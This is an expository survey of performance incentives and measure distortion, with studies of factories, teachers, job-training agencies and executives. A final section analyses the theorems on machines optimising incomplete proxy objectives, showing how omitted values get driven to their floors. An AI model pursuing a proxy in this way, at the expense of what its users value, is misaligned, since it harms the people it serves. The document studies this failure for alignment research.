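Evidence that people do whatever raises a measure is also not enough to show distortion. In a chapter of *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues, 2011), Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke discuss American job-training agencies, which earned awards when enough of their trainees had jobs. Critics feared that the agencies would enrol people who were easy to place. Some studies found that the agencies preferred such people, but this is a distortion only if the people they turned away would have gained more from the training, which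 is much harder to establish.

The chapter also distinguishes ways of raising a measure by how much damage they do. A salesperson who records a January sale in December makes the books misleading but wastes nothing, and a firm that knows about the habit can allow for it. Courty and Marschke call this *accounting manipulation*. They call manipulation that also uses up resources or does harm *gaming*, and doing useful work in the wrong proportions *marginal misallocation*.

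### Quantity bonuses and secret inspections

Between 2009 and 2012, Hong and colleagues followed 126 workers at five Chinese manufacturers of electronics, alarms and clocks. The workers did simple jobs, such as packing wall clocks or winding metal thread for clock modules. The factories counted each worker's output, but they inspected at most 5 per cent of the goods and did not record who had made a faulty one, so workers had little to lose from carelessness. During the experiment, the researchers' own inspectors secretly checked every unit and recorded who had made each mistake.

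After a baseline period, half of the workers received a letter offering a bonus for each unit above an hourly target, on average 24 per cent above normal output. The other half received a letter that only encouraged them to work hard. The two groups then swapped. Bonuses came to roughly 40 per cent of base pay.

The encouraging letter alone raised output by about 9 per cent over the baseline, and the bonus raised it by about 26 per cent. Comparing the two letters shows the effect of the money.

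| Effect of the bonus, compared with the letter alone | All workers | Workers on a flat hourly wage | Workers on a piece rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output per hour | +16.2% | +29.0% | +3.7% |
| Defect rate | +72.4% | +97.0% | No statistically significant change |

This is strong evidence of neglect because the researchers randomly chose who got the bonus first, observed each worker with and without it, and measured quality that the employer did not. The workers also knew that quality mattered to the factory.

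The difference between the last two columns is harder to interpret. Hong and colleagues argue that workers on a piece rate were already producing close to their limit, so a bonus could change little. But the factories, not the researchers, had chosen the base pay, usually to suit their main products. Workers on a piece rate may have sacrificed quality long before the experiment started. The same model predicts this, since a higher piece rate means less care. If so, the last column shows that a second incentive does little further damage to quality, but it doesn't show that piece rates leave quality unharmed. The published version of the paper, *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2018), also reports a statistically significant loss of quality only for workers on a flat wage.

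The bonus could be worthwhile even if it raises defects by a large percentage. If each unit could have at most one defect and fewer than about 16 per cent of units were faulty before the bonus, these average effects would still leave the factory with more sound units. But the factory could lose money if a faulty alarm costs it much more than a sound one earns. Hong and colleagues did not set out to calculate whether the bonus was profitable.

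### Teachers and test scores

The Kenyan scheme began in 1998, when a Dutch charity offered prizes to teachers at 50 of 100 primary schools, chosen at random. The prizes depended on how well all of a school's pupils in grades 4 to 8 did in the district's exams. The prizes included suits, tea sets and bed linen worth 21 to 43 per cent of a typical teacher's monthly salary, and 24 of the 50 schools won prizes.

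A school could have raised its average by discouraging weak pupils from sitting the exam, so the charity's formula counted every pupil enrolled at the start. Absent pupils received 15 out of 100 in most subjects, which is less than they could expect from guessing. The table gives the effects in the second year, when the teachers had seen how the scheme worked.

| Outcome | Effect of the scheme | Statistically significant at 5 per cent? |
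| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on the prize formula | +0.22 standard deviations | Yes |
| Pupils sitting the district exam | +7.0 percentage points | Yes |
| Score in the district exam | +0.14 standard deviations | No (at 10 per cent only) |
| Score in the charity's own exam, which earned no prizes | −0.02 standard deviations | No |
| Dropout rate | −0.8 percentage points | No |
| Teacher attendance | +0.2 percentage points | No |
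| Pupils given homework the day before | −0.8 percentage points | No |
| Extra sessions to prepare for exams | +7.4 percentage points | Yes |

Glewwe and colleagues calculate that about two thirds of the gain on the prize formula came from persuading more pupils to sit the exam. Absent pupils counted for about 13 points on average and pupils who sat the exam averaged 38, so each additional candidate raised the total by about 25 points even without learning anything. The charity had hoped that this part of the formula would keep children in school, but all the extra candidates would have stayed enrolled anyway.

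The results fit George Baker's model of distortion better than they fit the idea that drill crowds out discussion. The teachers put effort into things that raised the measure but otherwise did little for the pupils. Pupils in the prize schools also improved more on multiple-choice questions than on fill-in-the-blank questions, which suggests they had learned not to leave questions unanswered. But nothing the researchers measured got significantly worse.

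One likely reason is that the teachers had time to spare. They were absent from school about 20 per cent of the time, and the preparation sessions took place in the evenings, at weekends and in the holidays. They could therefore do extra preparation without taking time from their lessons.

The estimates are not precise enough to rule out some neglect, or some general learning. The effect on the charity's exam could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of about 0.14 standard deviations to a gain of about 0.11. The difference between the scheme's effects on the two exams is not statistically significant. The scheme was temporary, which gave teachers little reason to invest in learning that would show up years later. The gain on the formula disappeared the year after the scheme ended. A permanent scheme might also attract better teachers, although Glewwe and colleagues doubt that this would matter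 much in Kenya, where qualified people already queue for teaching posts.

A similar experiment in India had a better result. Muralidharan and Sundararaman also found more exam preparation and no improvement in teachers' attendance, but pupils did better on unfamiliar questions that tested understanding and in subjects that did not affect the teachers' pay. Glewwe and colleagues note that some of the unfamiliar questions were multiple choice, so test-taking skills may have helped.

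They also suggest that the form of the incentive may matter. Teachers may respond to a weak incentive based on the whole school's results with tricks that take little effort, while a strong incentive based on their own pupils' results may get them to teach better. But in Baker's model, a stronger incentive multiplies every kind of effort by the same factor, so it cannot improve the mix. A stronger incentive could improve the mix if schools exhaust the tricks. For example, a school that has already persuaded every pupil to sit the exam can raise its score further only by other means.

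American school reforms show clearer signs of neglect. In 1996–97, Chicago began to hold back pupils with low scores and put their schools on probation. According to Courty and Marschke's chapter, Jacob (2005) found that maths and reading achievement then rose sharply, but teachers shifted effort away from lower-stakes science and social studies. Schools also placed more pupils in special education and made more pupils repeat a year early. Glewwe and colleagues add that the gains were largest in the skills the high-stakes exam covered. Koretz (2002) estimated that a programme in Kentucky raised scores on the rewarded test by 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations but had a much smaller effect on another test.

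A gap between two tests is weaker evidence of neglect than a fall in an unrewarded subject. The gap suggests that the rewarded score overstates what pupils have learned, but they may still have learned something. Chicago's shift away from science and social studies is closer to what Holmstrom and Milgrom predicted. But Chicago applied its policy throughout its public schools, so researchers could not compare randomly chosen schools as they could in Kenya.

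Some responses to test-based incentives had nothing to do with teaching. Jacob and Levitt estimated that 4 to 5 per cent of Chicago's elementary school teachers helped their pupils cheat, and that cheating increased after high-stakes testing began. Figlio and Winicki found that school districts in Virginia served higher-calorie lunches on important test days.

### Job-training agencies

The US Job Training Partnership Act provides some of the most detailed evidence, because it combined performance awards with a randomised evaluation of whether the training raised earnings. Local agencies enrolled unemployed people and earned awards partly for the share of trainees who had a job when they left the programme. The training was meant to raise long-run earnings, which the awards did not measure.

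A training agency had up to 90 days after a person finished training to report whether that person had a job. Agencies therefore had an incentive to discharge people with jobs immediately and wait as long as possible to discharge the others. Courty and Marschke (in Heckman and colleagues) report that this timing raised the measured employment rate from 47.0 to 58.3 per cent, without the agencies training anyone better.

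The agencies had another opportunity at the end of the year. Suppose an agency needs a 60 per cent employment rate to win an award. It has discharged 100 people so far, and another 20 have finished training but have no job.

| People with jobs among the first 100 | Best number of the 20 to discharge this year | Final rate this year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 75 | 20 | 62.5% |
| 63 | 5 | 60% |
| 55 | 20 | 45.8% |

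An agency with 75 successes can discharge everyone and still win the award. With 63, it can discharge only five more failures and still win, so it holds the other 15 over to the next year. With 55, it has already lost the award and does best to discharge all of its failures this year. Courty and Marschke found this pattern in the records, where agencies doing either very well or badly discharged unemployed trainees faster at the end of the year than agencies close to the standard.

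The programme raised earnings less at agencies that manipulated their dates more. This could be because badly run agencies are also more inclined to manipulate. The evidence on timing is stronger because it doesn't depend only on comparing agencies. In June, the last month of the programme year, agencies were more likely to cut training short, and people who trained in June gained less. Courty and Marschke conclude that staff were spending time on the figures instead of on training, which makes this a case of gaming.

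In the early 1990s the government began to count jobs three months after training instead of at discharge, and stopped rewarding agencies for keeping costs low. Officials thought that both old measures encouraged quick placements over real training. Marschke (2002) found that they were right about counting jobs at discharge. The three-month measure appears to have encouraged the kinds of intensive training that raise long-term earnings, though some agencies may also have started offering short-term help, such as travel allowances, to keep people in work until the follow-up.

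The officials seem to have been wrong about cost. Once agencies were no longer judged on it, they offered more vocational classes, which were the longest and most expensive of the main kinds of training and raised earnings the least. The cost measure had discouraged this poor use of money, although it had looked like a distortion.

Courty describes the history of these measures as a feedback loop. The federal agency sets a measure, local managers learn to game it, the agency notices and revises it, and the managers may find a new way to game it. An evaluation in the first year of an incentive scheme may therefore underestimate the distortion. The Kenyan prizes also had a larger effect on formula scores in their second year than in their first.

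Bonuses can also have uneven effects when some tasks are measured better than others, even if no one manipulates the measures. Jobcentre Plus, the British public employment service, tried team bonuses based on five targets. Burgess and colleagues (2003) found that the bonuses increased job placements, which were easy to count, but had little effect on quality, which the agency measured less precisely.

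### Does a measure get worse once it is rewarded?

All of these researchers needed information about the unpaid work itself. Courty and Marschke (2008), in *A general test for distortions in performance measures*, proposed a method that does not require it. The method uses data on the measure and on true value from before and after the reward began, and the researcher does not need to know what the agents did differently.

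The method relies on Baker's point that rewarding a measure can weaken its correlation with true value. Once the reward begins, agents work harder wherever effort raises the measure. If that effort also raises true value, the two still move together; otherwise, the measure starts to vary for reasons unrelated to true value, and the correlation falls.

Suppose a laboratory pays its scientists a salary, and good and bad times for the field shift both the patent count and true value by the same random amount, which has a variance of 1. The correlation between the two is then 1. The laboratory now starts paying 2 per patent. In half the weeks, a scientist sees a way to get one patent per unit of effort. Effort e costs the scientist ½e², so the scientist puts in 2 units. In the other weeks, extra effort yields no patents, so the scientist makes none.

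| Effect on true value of the extra effort | Correlation | Covariance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No bonus, so no extra effort | 1 | 1 |
| Raises it as much as it raises the patent count | 1 | 2 |
| None | 0.71 | 1 |
| Reduces it as much as it raises the patent count | 0 | 0 |

A fall in the correlation shows that the measure is distorted. A fall in the covariance shows that people are doing things that raise the measure but reduce true value, provided that incentives as a whole have not weakened, because weaker incentives could also reduce the covariance.

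The test can miss a distortion that affects everyone equally. If every teacher in a district replaced the same amount of discussion with the same amount of drill, scores would rise by the same amount in every class and education would also change by the same amount in every class, so the correlation between the two across classes would not change. The test therefore depends on some agents having more opportunity than others to raise the measure easily, or on these opportunities changing over time.

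Courty and Marschke applied the test to the job-training programme, using its switch to measures taken three months after training. They found some evidence that the link between these measures and the programme's true goal weakened once awards depended on them. Sloof and van Praag (2014), in *Testing for Distortions in Performance Measures*, call this evidence weak support.

Sloof and van Praag applied the same test to company executives. They studied American firms that began to pay their boards according to economic value added, which is profit after tax minus a charge for the capital the firm uses. As the true value, they used the return to shareholders relative to that of similar firms. In 34 firms, the average correlation between economic value added and this relative return fell from 0.30 in the eight years before the change to 0.07 in the eight years after. In similar firms that did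 not adopt the measure, the correlation rose slightly.

Part of this fall in correlation would probably have happened even if the firms had not adopted the measure, so it is weaker evidence of distortion than it looks. A firm is more likely to adopt a measure that has recently tracked its share price well, and an unusually high correlation tends to fall back by itself. To allow for this, Sloof and van Praag made a second comparison with firms that had started with the same correlation.

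| Comparison firms | Extra fall in correlation, 8 years either side | Extra fall in correlation, 10 years either side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same industry and similar size | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Same correlation beforehand | 0.16 | 0.09 (not statistically significant) |

About half of the apparent distortion remains over eight years, and less than half over ten. The laboratory example doesn't have this problem, because the laboratory did not choose its measure because of a lucky run.

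Sloof and van Praag also conclude that the executives gamed the measure, because the covariance fell relative to the comparison firms. This is less convincing, because most of the difference comes from a large rise among the comparison firms. The covariance fell only slightly in the firms that adopted the measure, and in most of their comparisons the fall was not statistically significant. Sloof and van Praag point out that economic value added may still be less distorted than any practical alternative, since their test can only show that a measure is imperfect.

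### Studies that find no neglect

Several field experiments have found that stronger incentives for quantity leave quality unchanged, including three listed by Hong and colleagues: Shearer (2004), Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2005), and Hossain and List (2012). Englmaier, Roider and Sunde (2014) made the piece rate more noticeable to workers, which raised productivity without significantly affecting quality. Manthei and Sliwka (2014) found that using objective performance measures increased profits at a retail bank where employees had several tasks.

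Al-Ubaydli and colleagues found that workers on a piece rate did better work than workers on a flat wage, which is hard to reconcile with the basic multitask model. One possible explanation is that workers take a piece rate as a sign that the employer can check what they produce, which would give them a reason to be careful.

Goodwill may be another reason. Hossain and Li (2014) found that workers offered a generous piece rate improved the quality of their work, although quality did not affect their pay. Kim and Slonim (2012) found that a high flat wage made data entry more accurate without changing its speed. In the teacher example, these results would mean that the unpaid motivation k depends on how well the employer treats teachers, so a generous bonus might increase effort on both tasks.

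The evidence from medicine is mixed. Report cards on hospitals and doctors reward performance through reputation instead of pay. Dranove and colleagues (2003) found that providers treated less severely ill patients after such cards appeared, and concluded that the cards did more harm than good. Hong and colleagues also cite Lu's 2012 study of published nursing home quality scores as giving the theory some support.

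Mullen, Frank and Rosenthal (2010) found that paying for performance had no noticeable effect on either the rewarded or the unrewarded aspects of care. This is evidence against such payments working, but it is weak evidence about neglect, because a bonus that does not get doctors to do more of the rewarded work cannot displace other work. Hospitals may respond weakly to bonuses for a similar reason to the Chinese piece-rate workers. They already have to publish many of their quality figures, which gives them an incentive to improve those figures without a bonus.

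The effect can also differ between people who face the same incentive. Fryer and Holden (2012) paid pupils for good academic performance and found harmful side effects among low achievers but not high achievers. This result has limited relevance to employment because pupils benefit from their own studying, while most workers produce something for someone else.

### What seems to decide whether neglect appears

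The best-supported explanation is that people neglect unpaid work when nobody can trace it to them. Hossain and List ran their experiment in one of the factories that Hong and colleagues later used, but with tasks whose quality the managers could observe, and the bonus did not reduce quality. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

An experiment with academic referees, who advise journals on whether to publish papers, provides a neater comparison because the same people did both kinds of work. Chetty, Saez and Sandor paid referees of the *Journal of Public Economics* for meeting a deadline, and the referees submitted their reports much sooner. The quality of their recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, did not fall, but their reports to the papers' authors, who did not know their names, became slightly shorter.

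Employers can also make workers pay for poor quality. In Lazear's study of a company that installed car windscreens, workers on piece rates had to replace badly fitted windscreens at their own expense. Quality did not fall, but this is no evidence against the theory, because the company had in effect put a price on quality.

Monitoring may not explain every failure to find neglect. Hong and colleagues did not vary how closely the managers watched, so their experiment cannot show that secrecy caused the difference. Others could test this explanation by telling workers that an inspector will trace faults to them. If it is right, this should remove most of the damage from a quantity bonus, even if a fault does not reduce their pay.

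Spare capacity probably matters as well. The Kenyan teachers could add preparation sessions without teaching less, whereas a factory worker who speeds up has less time for each unit. In the model, effort on one of the teachers' tasks hardly makes the other harder, while the factory worker's tasks are close substitutes. A bonus is therefore more likely to displace other work when an employee is already working at full capacity.

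People may also neglect part of a job without calculating that they would benefit from doing so. *Performance evaluation criteria and information processing in complex decision making*, by He, Kuang and colleagues, reports laboratory experiments in which participants assessed a company's subsidiary. The experimenters told some participants they would be judged on how they carried out the task, and told others they would be judged on how their advice served the company's goals. The first group gave higher profit estimates when the same accounts used smaller units, and therefore bigger numbers. The choice of units made no significant difference to the second group's estimates.

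A further experiment found that people judged on how they carried out the task relied more on the headline profit and attended less to whether it came from lasting or one-off sources. The experiments concern the standard people are judged by, not pay for a partial measure, but they suggest that a narrow standard can lead people to overlook information even when they have no reason to ignore it.

### Do employers set pay according to risk or distortion?

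The models also predict that employers will offer weaker incentives where results are noisier and where the measure is more distorted. The prediction about noise has little support in studies of executives, sharecroppers and franchised outlets. Prendergast also collected seven studies of other kinds of work, including Japanese subcontracting, natural gas contracts, sales jobs and gold mining, and found little systematic pattern. The true support may be weaker still, because studies that confirm a theory are more likely to be published.

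Risk may still affect which contracts people get. If the farmers who mind risk least also choose the riskiest crops, they will have strong incentives in risky settings, which hides the trade-off between risk and incentives. After accounting for how landlords and tenants match up, Ackerberg and Botticini found that wealthier farmers, who can better survive a bad harvest, were more likely to pay a fixed rent and keep the whole crop, as the theory of risk predicts.

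Most tests also leave out how much freedom the agent has, which on Prendergast's account links uncertainty to pay. Researchers can observe pay and estimate uncertainty, but they rarely observe this freedom. Uncertainty then appears to strengthen incentives, even if the agent's aversion to risk is weakening them.

Distortion complicates the tests further. If results are easier to manipulate in uncertain settings, perhaps because accounting standards there are poor, employers would offer weaker incentives in those settings even if nobody minded risk. A finding that noisier jobs have weaker incentives would therefore not show whether employers were worried about risk or manipulation.

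A complex job has more parts that a measure can miss, which favors weaker incentives, but the employer is also less able to tell the worker what to do, which favors stronger ones. Prendergast expects the second effect to outweigh the first only where a good overall measure of performance exists.

The evidence that employers respond to distortion is more direct. Gibbs and colleagues (2009) found that car dealerships, in their managers' contracts, gave less weight to measures that discouraged cooperation or encouraged a focus on the short term. The dealerships also chose measures that complemented each other and used discretionary bonuses to correct the remaining imbalance. This is roughly what the models recommend. However, these contracts are evidence only of what employers believe about their measures, and the officials who abolished the cost measure in job training were just as sure about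 theirs.

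## What happens when a machine optimises an objective that leaves out things its user values?

When the things a user values depend on the same limited resources, a machine that optimises an incomplete objective moves those resources away from whatever the objective leaves out. The user often gains at first, because the things included in the objective improve, but loses later. The size of the loss depends mostly on how far the omitted things can decline.

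The computer scientist Stuart Russell warned that a system whose objective covers only some variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2020, models this idea and proves two theorems about it. One of the paper's published reviews noted that Russell had already made the point informally (NeurIPS, 2020).

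### The model

A state of the world is a list of numbers s = (s₁, s₂, …), one for each of L *attributes* that the user values. Raising any attribute raises both the true value U(s) and C(s), the use of a shared resource such as money, time or space on a screen. Only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, so at some point raising one attribute requires lowering another. Each attribute i also has a floor bᵢ, its lowest possible value. U and C are continuous, meaning that small changes in the state cause only small changes in value and resource use.

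The user cannot write U down, so they give the machine a proxy that depends on only J of the L attributes and rises with each of them. The remaining attributes are the omitted attributes. The machine changes the world gradually, passing only through possible states, and pushes the proxy towards its highest reachable level, or upwards without limit if there is none. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about the machine's path. The machine has no cost of effort, so, unlike a worker, it keeps raising the proxy however small the next gain.

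One example is a system that chooses what to show people on an online platform. The designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure, quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers put only revenue and quality into the proxy.

### Omitted attributes fall to their floors

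Theorem 1 applies to any proxy that is continuous and strictly increasing in the attributes it includes. If the world settles at a state s\*, every omitted attribute is at its floor there. To prove this, suppose an omitted attribute k is above its floor in s\*.

1. Lower sₖ a little. This frees some of the resource, because C rises with every attribute, and leaves the proxy unchanged, because the proxy does not mention k.
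2. Spend the freed resource on a named attribute j. Since C is continuous, some small increase in sⱼ fits within the constraint.
3. The new state is possible and has a higher proxy value than s\*, so the machine would not have settled at s\*.

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example with two attributes, happiness x and beauty y. Neither can fall below zero, the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and the true value is x + y. The best state has 3.32 of each, for a value of 6.64. A machine that maximises only x ends with 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. If it starts from the best state, giving up the first 0.1 of beauty adds 0.094 of happiness, so the user loses almost nothing. Giving up the last 0.1 of beauty adds only about 0.005. The machine makes both trades because each one raises the proxy, x.

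The proof doesn't depend on what the user wants, so, as Neth points out, it also covers a proxy made only of things the user doesn't value. Someone who cares about x may ask for y because the two have always risen and fallen together. If x and y compete for resources, the machine reduces x to its minimum and the correlation disappears, much as the link between patents and discoveries weakened once the laboratory began to pay for patents.

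The user can end up better or worse off, depending on where they start. In Neth's example, utility falls from 6 to 4.25 for a user who starts with 3 of each attribute, but rises from 4 to 4.25 for one who starts with 2 of each.

### When the loss has no limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then ask when every incomplete proxy can do unlimited damage. They call optimisation *u-costly* if it takes the true value to u or below in the long run, whatever path the machine follows. In Theorem 2 they prove that these two conditions are equivalent:

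- For every u, the set {s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u} is compact.
- For every u, every continuous and strictly increasing proxy that omits at least one attribute, and every omitted attribute k, there is a number B such that optimisation is u-costly if bₖ < B.

A set of states is *compact* if it is closed, meaning that it includes its boundary, and bounded, meaning that it doesn't stretch to infinity. This set is closed because U and C are continuous, so only boundedness matters. Loosely, boundedness means that nobody can keep changing the world in the same direction forever while staying within the limit set by C and keeping U at or above u. The set ignores the floors, which enter only through B.

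The proof that compactness leads to harm uses the swap again. Among the feasible states worth at least u, one has the highest proxy value, because a continuous function has a maximum on a compact set. If the floor is low enough, lowering an omitted attribute in that state and using the freed resource on a named one raises the proxy value further. The machine can therefore reach a higher proxy value than any feasible state worth at least u. It will eventually pass that maximum, and from then on the true value is below u.

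If the feasible set is unbounded, some incomplete proxies are harmless. In Neth's example, the constraint is x + y ≤ 5 and the true value is x + 2y, so moving one unit of resource from x to y raises the true value by 1. A machine that maximises y and ignores x therefore raises the true value without limit, while one that maximises x and ignores y lowers it without limit.

One NeurIPS reviewer complained that Theorem 2 comes close to restating its own condition, and that the assumption that everything strictly increases does a lot of the work. The complaint seems fair, since nobody could look at a real platform and see whether a set of states is compact. Proposition 1 is more useful because it gives conditions on the attributes themselves. It relies on the *sensitivity* of an attribute,

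(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ),

which is the true value gained by putting one more unit of the shared resource into attribute i. The set is compact for every u if

- the sensitivity of each attribute never rises as the attribute grows, and tends to zero;
- U and C are *additively separable*, meaning that each is a sum of terms, one per attribute;
- an extra unit of any attribute always uses at least some fixed amount η > 0 of the resource.

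To keep raising a named attribute forever, the machine has to keep reducing something else. Each unit of resource it moves increases true value by the sensitivity of the named attribute, which tends to zero, and decreases it by the sensitivity of the omitted attribute, which never falls as that attribute is depleted. Eventually each transfer lowers true value overall. Because the omitted attribute's sensitivity is at least η, each further unit lost removes at least η of true value, so the losses add up without limit.

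### An example that meets the conditions

Suppose the true value is s₁ + s₂. An attribute at level s uses s + eˢ of the resource, and the two attributes together can use at most 2. Raising either attribute by one unit always uses at least one unit of the resource. The sensitivity is 1/(1 + eˢ), which is close to 1 when s is very low and tends to zero as s grows, so all the conditions of Proposition 1 hold.

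The proxy is s₁ alone. The table follows a machine that wastes nothing and so always uses the whole resource.

| s₁ (named) | s₂ (omitted) | Sensitivity of s₁ | Sensitivity of s₂ | True value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −2 | 1.04 | 0.88 | 0.26 | −0.96 |
| −0.66 | 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.38 | −0.16 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.67 | −1 | 0.34 | 0.73 | −0.33 |
| 1.04 | −2 | 0.26 | 0.88 | −0.96 |
| 1.67 | −5 | 0.16 | 0.99 | −3.3 |
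| 2.27 | −10 | 0.09 | 1.00 | −7.7 |
| 3.87 | −50 | 0.02 | 1.00 | −46 |

The user starts with too little of s₁, so the machine helps at first. The true value rises while s₁ has a higher sensitivity than s₂, peaks where their sensitivities are equal, and then falls. The proxy rises throughout the table, even as the true value falls. To raise s₁ from 3.87 to 5, the machine would lower s₂ from −50 to about −151.

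The outcome depends on how low s₂ can go. If it cannot fall below −1, the machine stops there and leaves the user with a utility of −0.33, which is higher than at the start. With a floor of −2, the user ends exactly where they began, and with any lower floor they would have been better off not running the machine. In the terms of Theorem 2, B is about −5 for u = −3.3 and about −50 for u = −46.

Any proxy that increases with s₁ produces the same result, even one that levels off, because a slightly higher s₁ still scores better than a slightly lower one.

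### The platform example

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's platform example does not meet the conditions of Theorem 2, although they write that it does. The true value is the sum of the four attributes, and the constraint is that their squares add up to at most 100. An attribute's square rises with the attribute only while the attribute is positive. Lowering an attribute below zero uses more of the resource, so the machine gains nothing by doing this to an omitted attribute. No possible state is worth less than −20, so the loss cannot be unlimited.

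A machine that maximises revenue plus quality ends with 7.07 of each and no diversity or well-being. That state is worth 14.1 to the platform's designers, whereas the best state has 5 of each of the four attributes and is worth 20. Running the machine leaves the designers worse off if they started from a state worth more than 14.1.

| Start (revenue, quality, diversity, well-being) | Value at the start | Value at the end | Change |
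| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 16 | 14.1 | −1.9 |
| (0, 0, 7.07, 7.07) | 14.1 | 14.1 | 0 |
| (3, 3, 3, 3) | 12 | 14.1 | +2.1 |

Starting from the state in the top row, the value can climb to 20 before it falls. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plot a similar rise and fall, and report that the machine eventually makes things worse whichever two attributes the proxy includes. This final loss is expected because the platform they imagine starts with high diversity and well-being. A platform with a poor starting point would gain.

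Neth distinguishes two measures of the damage. *Ideal proxy loss* is the best possible value minus the value the proxy leads to, here 5.9. *Actual proxy loss* is the starting value minus the final value, so it is negative when the machine helps. If the designers could measure all four attributes, they should be willing to give up as much as 5.9 in value to do so, even if the incomplete proxy already improves on the status quo.

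In the platform example, each attribute added to the proxy raises the value reached, from 10 with one attribute to 14.1 with two, 17.3 with three and 20 with all four. Under the conditions of Theorem 2, adding attributes does not bring this steady improvement. Even if a proxy included 99 of 100 attributes, the loss would have no limit if the last attribute could fall without limit.

### When an omitted attribute helps the proxy

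In the model, attributes only compete with each other, but in practice an omitted attribute often helps to produce one that the objective includes. For example, people who feel better for using a platform may come back more often and see more adverts.

Suppose the platform has 20 units of resources and spends y of them on the community and the rest on advertising. Each unit spent on advertising brings in one unit of revenue, and a healthy community brings in a further h√y. The designers also value the community's well-being for its own sake, at 4√y, but the machine maximises only revenue.

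| How much the community helps revenue (h) | Spending on the community | Revenue | True value | Best possible true value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 24 |
| 2 | 1 | 21 | 25 | 29 |
| 4 | 4 | 24 | 32 | 36 |

If spending on the community doesn't raise revenue, the machine spends nothing on it, as in Theorem 1. If it does, the machine spends on the community until another unit would bring in more revenue if spent on advertising. The swap in the proof then fails, because cutting community spending further would lose more revenue than the freed resources could bring in. Similarly, in the platform example with squares, pushing well-being below zero would reduce the revenue the platform could achieve.

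The machine still spends too little on the community, because its objective leaves out the 4√y. The shortfall from the best possible value is 4 in every row, but this is a peculiarity of the formulas. The protection lasts only while caring for the community is a good way to earn revenue. If the machine finds that frequent notifications bring people back just as well, h drops to zero and so does spending on the community.

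*When Goodharting is optimal*, an essay about machines that are uncertain which of several rewards is the right one, describes the same effect in terms of gains from trade. One-sided optimisation does less harm when pursuing one goal also serves another, and more harm when it damages the other. Suppose that accurate headlines attract fewer clicks than misleading ones. A machine that maximises clicks will then reduce accuracy even when accurate headlines are no harder to write.

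### Naming every attribute with the wrong weights

Listing everything the user values is not enough, because the machine also needs to know how the user would trade the attributes off. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows this for a bounded set of possible states and a proxy that, like the true value, rises with every attribute. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. Optimising such a proxy can lead to a state whose true value is η or less if and only if the frontier contains such a state.

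In one example, a machine that buys ingredients and prepares meals for a restaurant has an objective that includes both the number of meals and the customers' satisfaction. If the two are weighted wrongly, it buys the cheapest ingredients, serves as many meals as possible and sacrifices satisfaction completely.

Cross and colleagues prove that a harmful proxy exists but acknowledge that their proof doesn't show how likely one is. The platform example gives some idea of how wrong the weights have to be. For any set of positive weights, the final value is 20 times the cosine of the angle between those weights and the true ones, the same angle Baker used to describe performance measures. A proxy that gives revenue twice its proper weight still leads to 18.9, but one that gives it ten times its proper weight leads to 12.8. Naming only revenue and quality leads to 14.1, so a complete list with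 bad weights can be worse than an incomplete list with good ones.

In the example with s₁ and s₂, the contrast between a low weight and none at all is greater.

| Weight on s₁ relative to s₂ | Final s₁ | Final s₂ | Final true value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.61 | −0.87 | −0.26 |
| 10 | 2.2 | −9.2 | −7 |
| 100 | 4.6 | −102 | −97 |
| s₂ omitted | no limit | no limit | no limit |

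Any positive weight on s₂ eventually stops the machine, but if the weight is very small, the machine stops too late for the weight to help much.

Cross and colleagues also study errors that don't involve attributes. In one example, a machine controls a railway junction with four possible states, one of which is a crash. Its objective matches the human one on the other three states but gives the crash the highest score. That match gives little protection, because the machine looks for the state with the highest score.

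### Which assumptions the result depends on

Hadfield-Menell's doctoral dissertation, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), attributes the damage to the combination of an incomplete objective and attributes that share resources. If an omitted attribute doesn't compete for resources with anything the proxy includes, the machine gains nothing by reducing it, though it has no reason to protect that attribute either.

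When resources are being wasted, removing the waste can improve several things at once. The model represents waste as a state that uses less than the available resource. In Neth's example, a user with 2 each of happiness and beauty uses only 8 of the 20 units. The machine can raise happiness to 4 without reducing beauty, which takes the true value from 4 to 6. It then sacrifices beauty for more happiness, and the true value falls to 4.25. The model rules out better technology that would loosen the resource constraint, but a machine that invented it would presumably spend the new resources on the attributes named in its objective too.

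The result also depends on how far an omitted attribute can fall. Neth objects that compactness is too weak a condition to explain why proxies fail, because the user can end up better off than at the start if omitted attributes cannot fall far. Neth also finds the condition too strong, because it rules out any true value with a lower limit, and surely a proxy can fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

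The objection about lower limits is right, but it weakens the argument less than it may seem to. If we replace the true value v in the example with s₁ and s₂ by 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ), which always lies between 0 and 1, the user still ranks every state the same way and the machine behaves as before. The value starts at 0.28, rises to 0.5, and is about 10⁻²⁰ by the time s₂ reaches −50. Theorem 2 no longer applies, but the user still ends up practically at the worst possible outcome. When only the user's ranking of states matters, an unlimited loss means only that the outcome gets about as bad as it can.

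Neth proposes two conditions to replace compactness, and both combine with Theorem 1:

- *Minimal Balance*: in every possible state that maximises the true value, at least one omitted attribute is above its floor. Optimising the proxy then never leads to the best state.
- *Actual Balance*: some omitted attribute is above its floor now, and every possible state in which it is at its floor is worse than the present one. Optimising the proxy then leaves the user worse off than doing nothing.

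In the happiness and beauty example, Minimal Balance always holds because the best state has plenty of beauty. Actual Balance holds for a user who starts with 3 of each. It fails for a user who starts with 2 of each, and that user gains.

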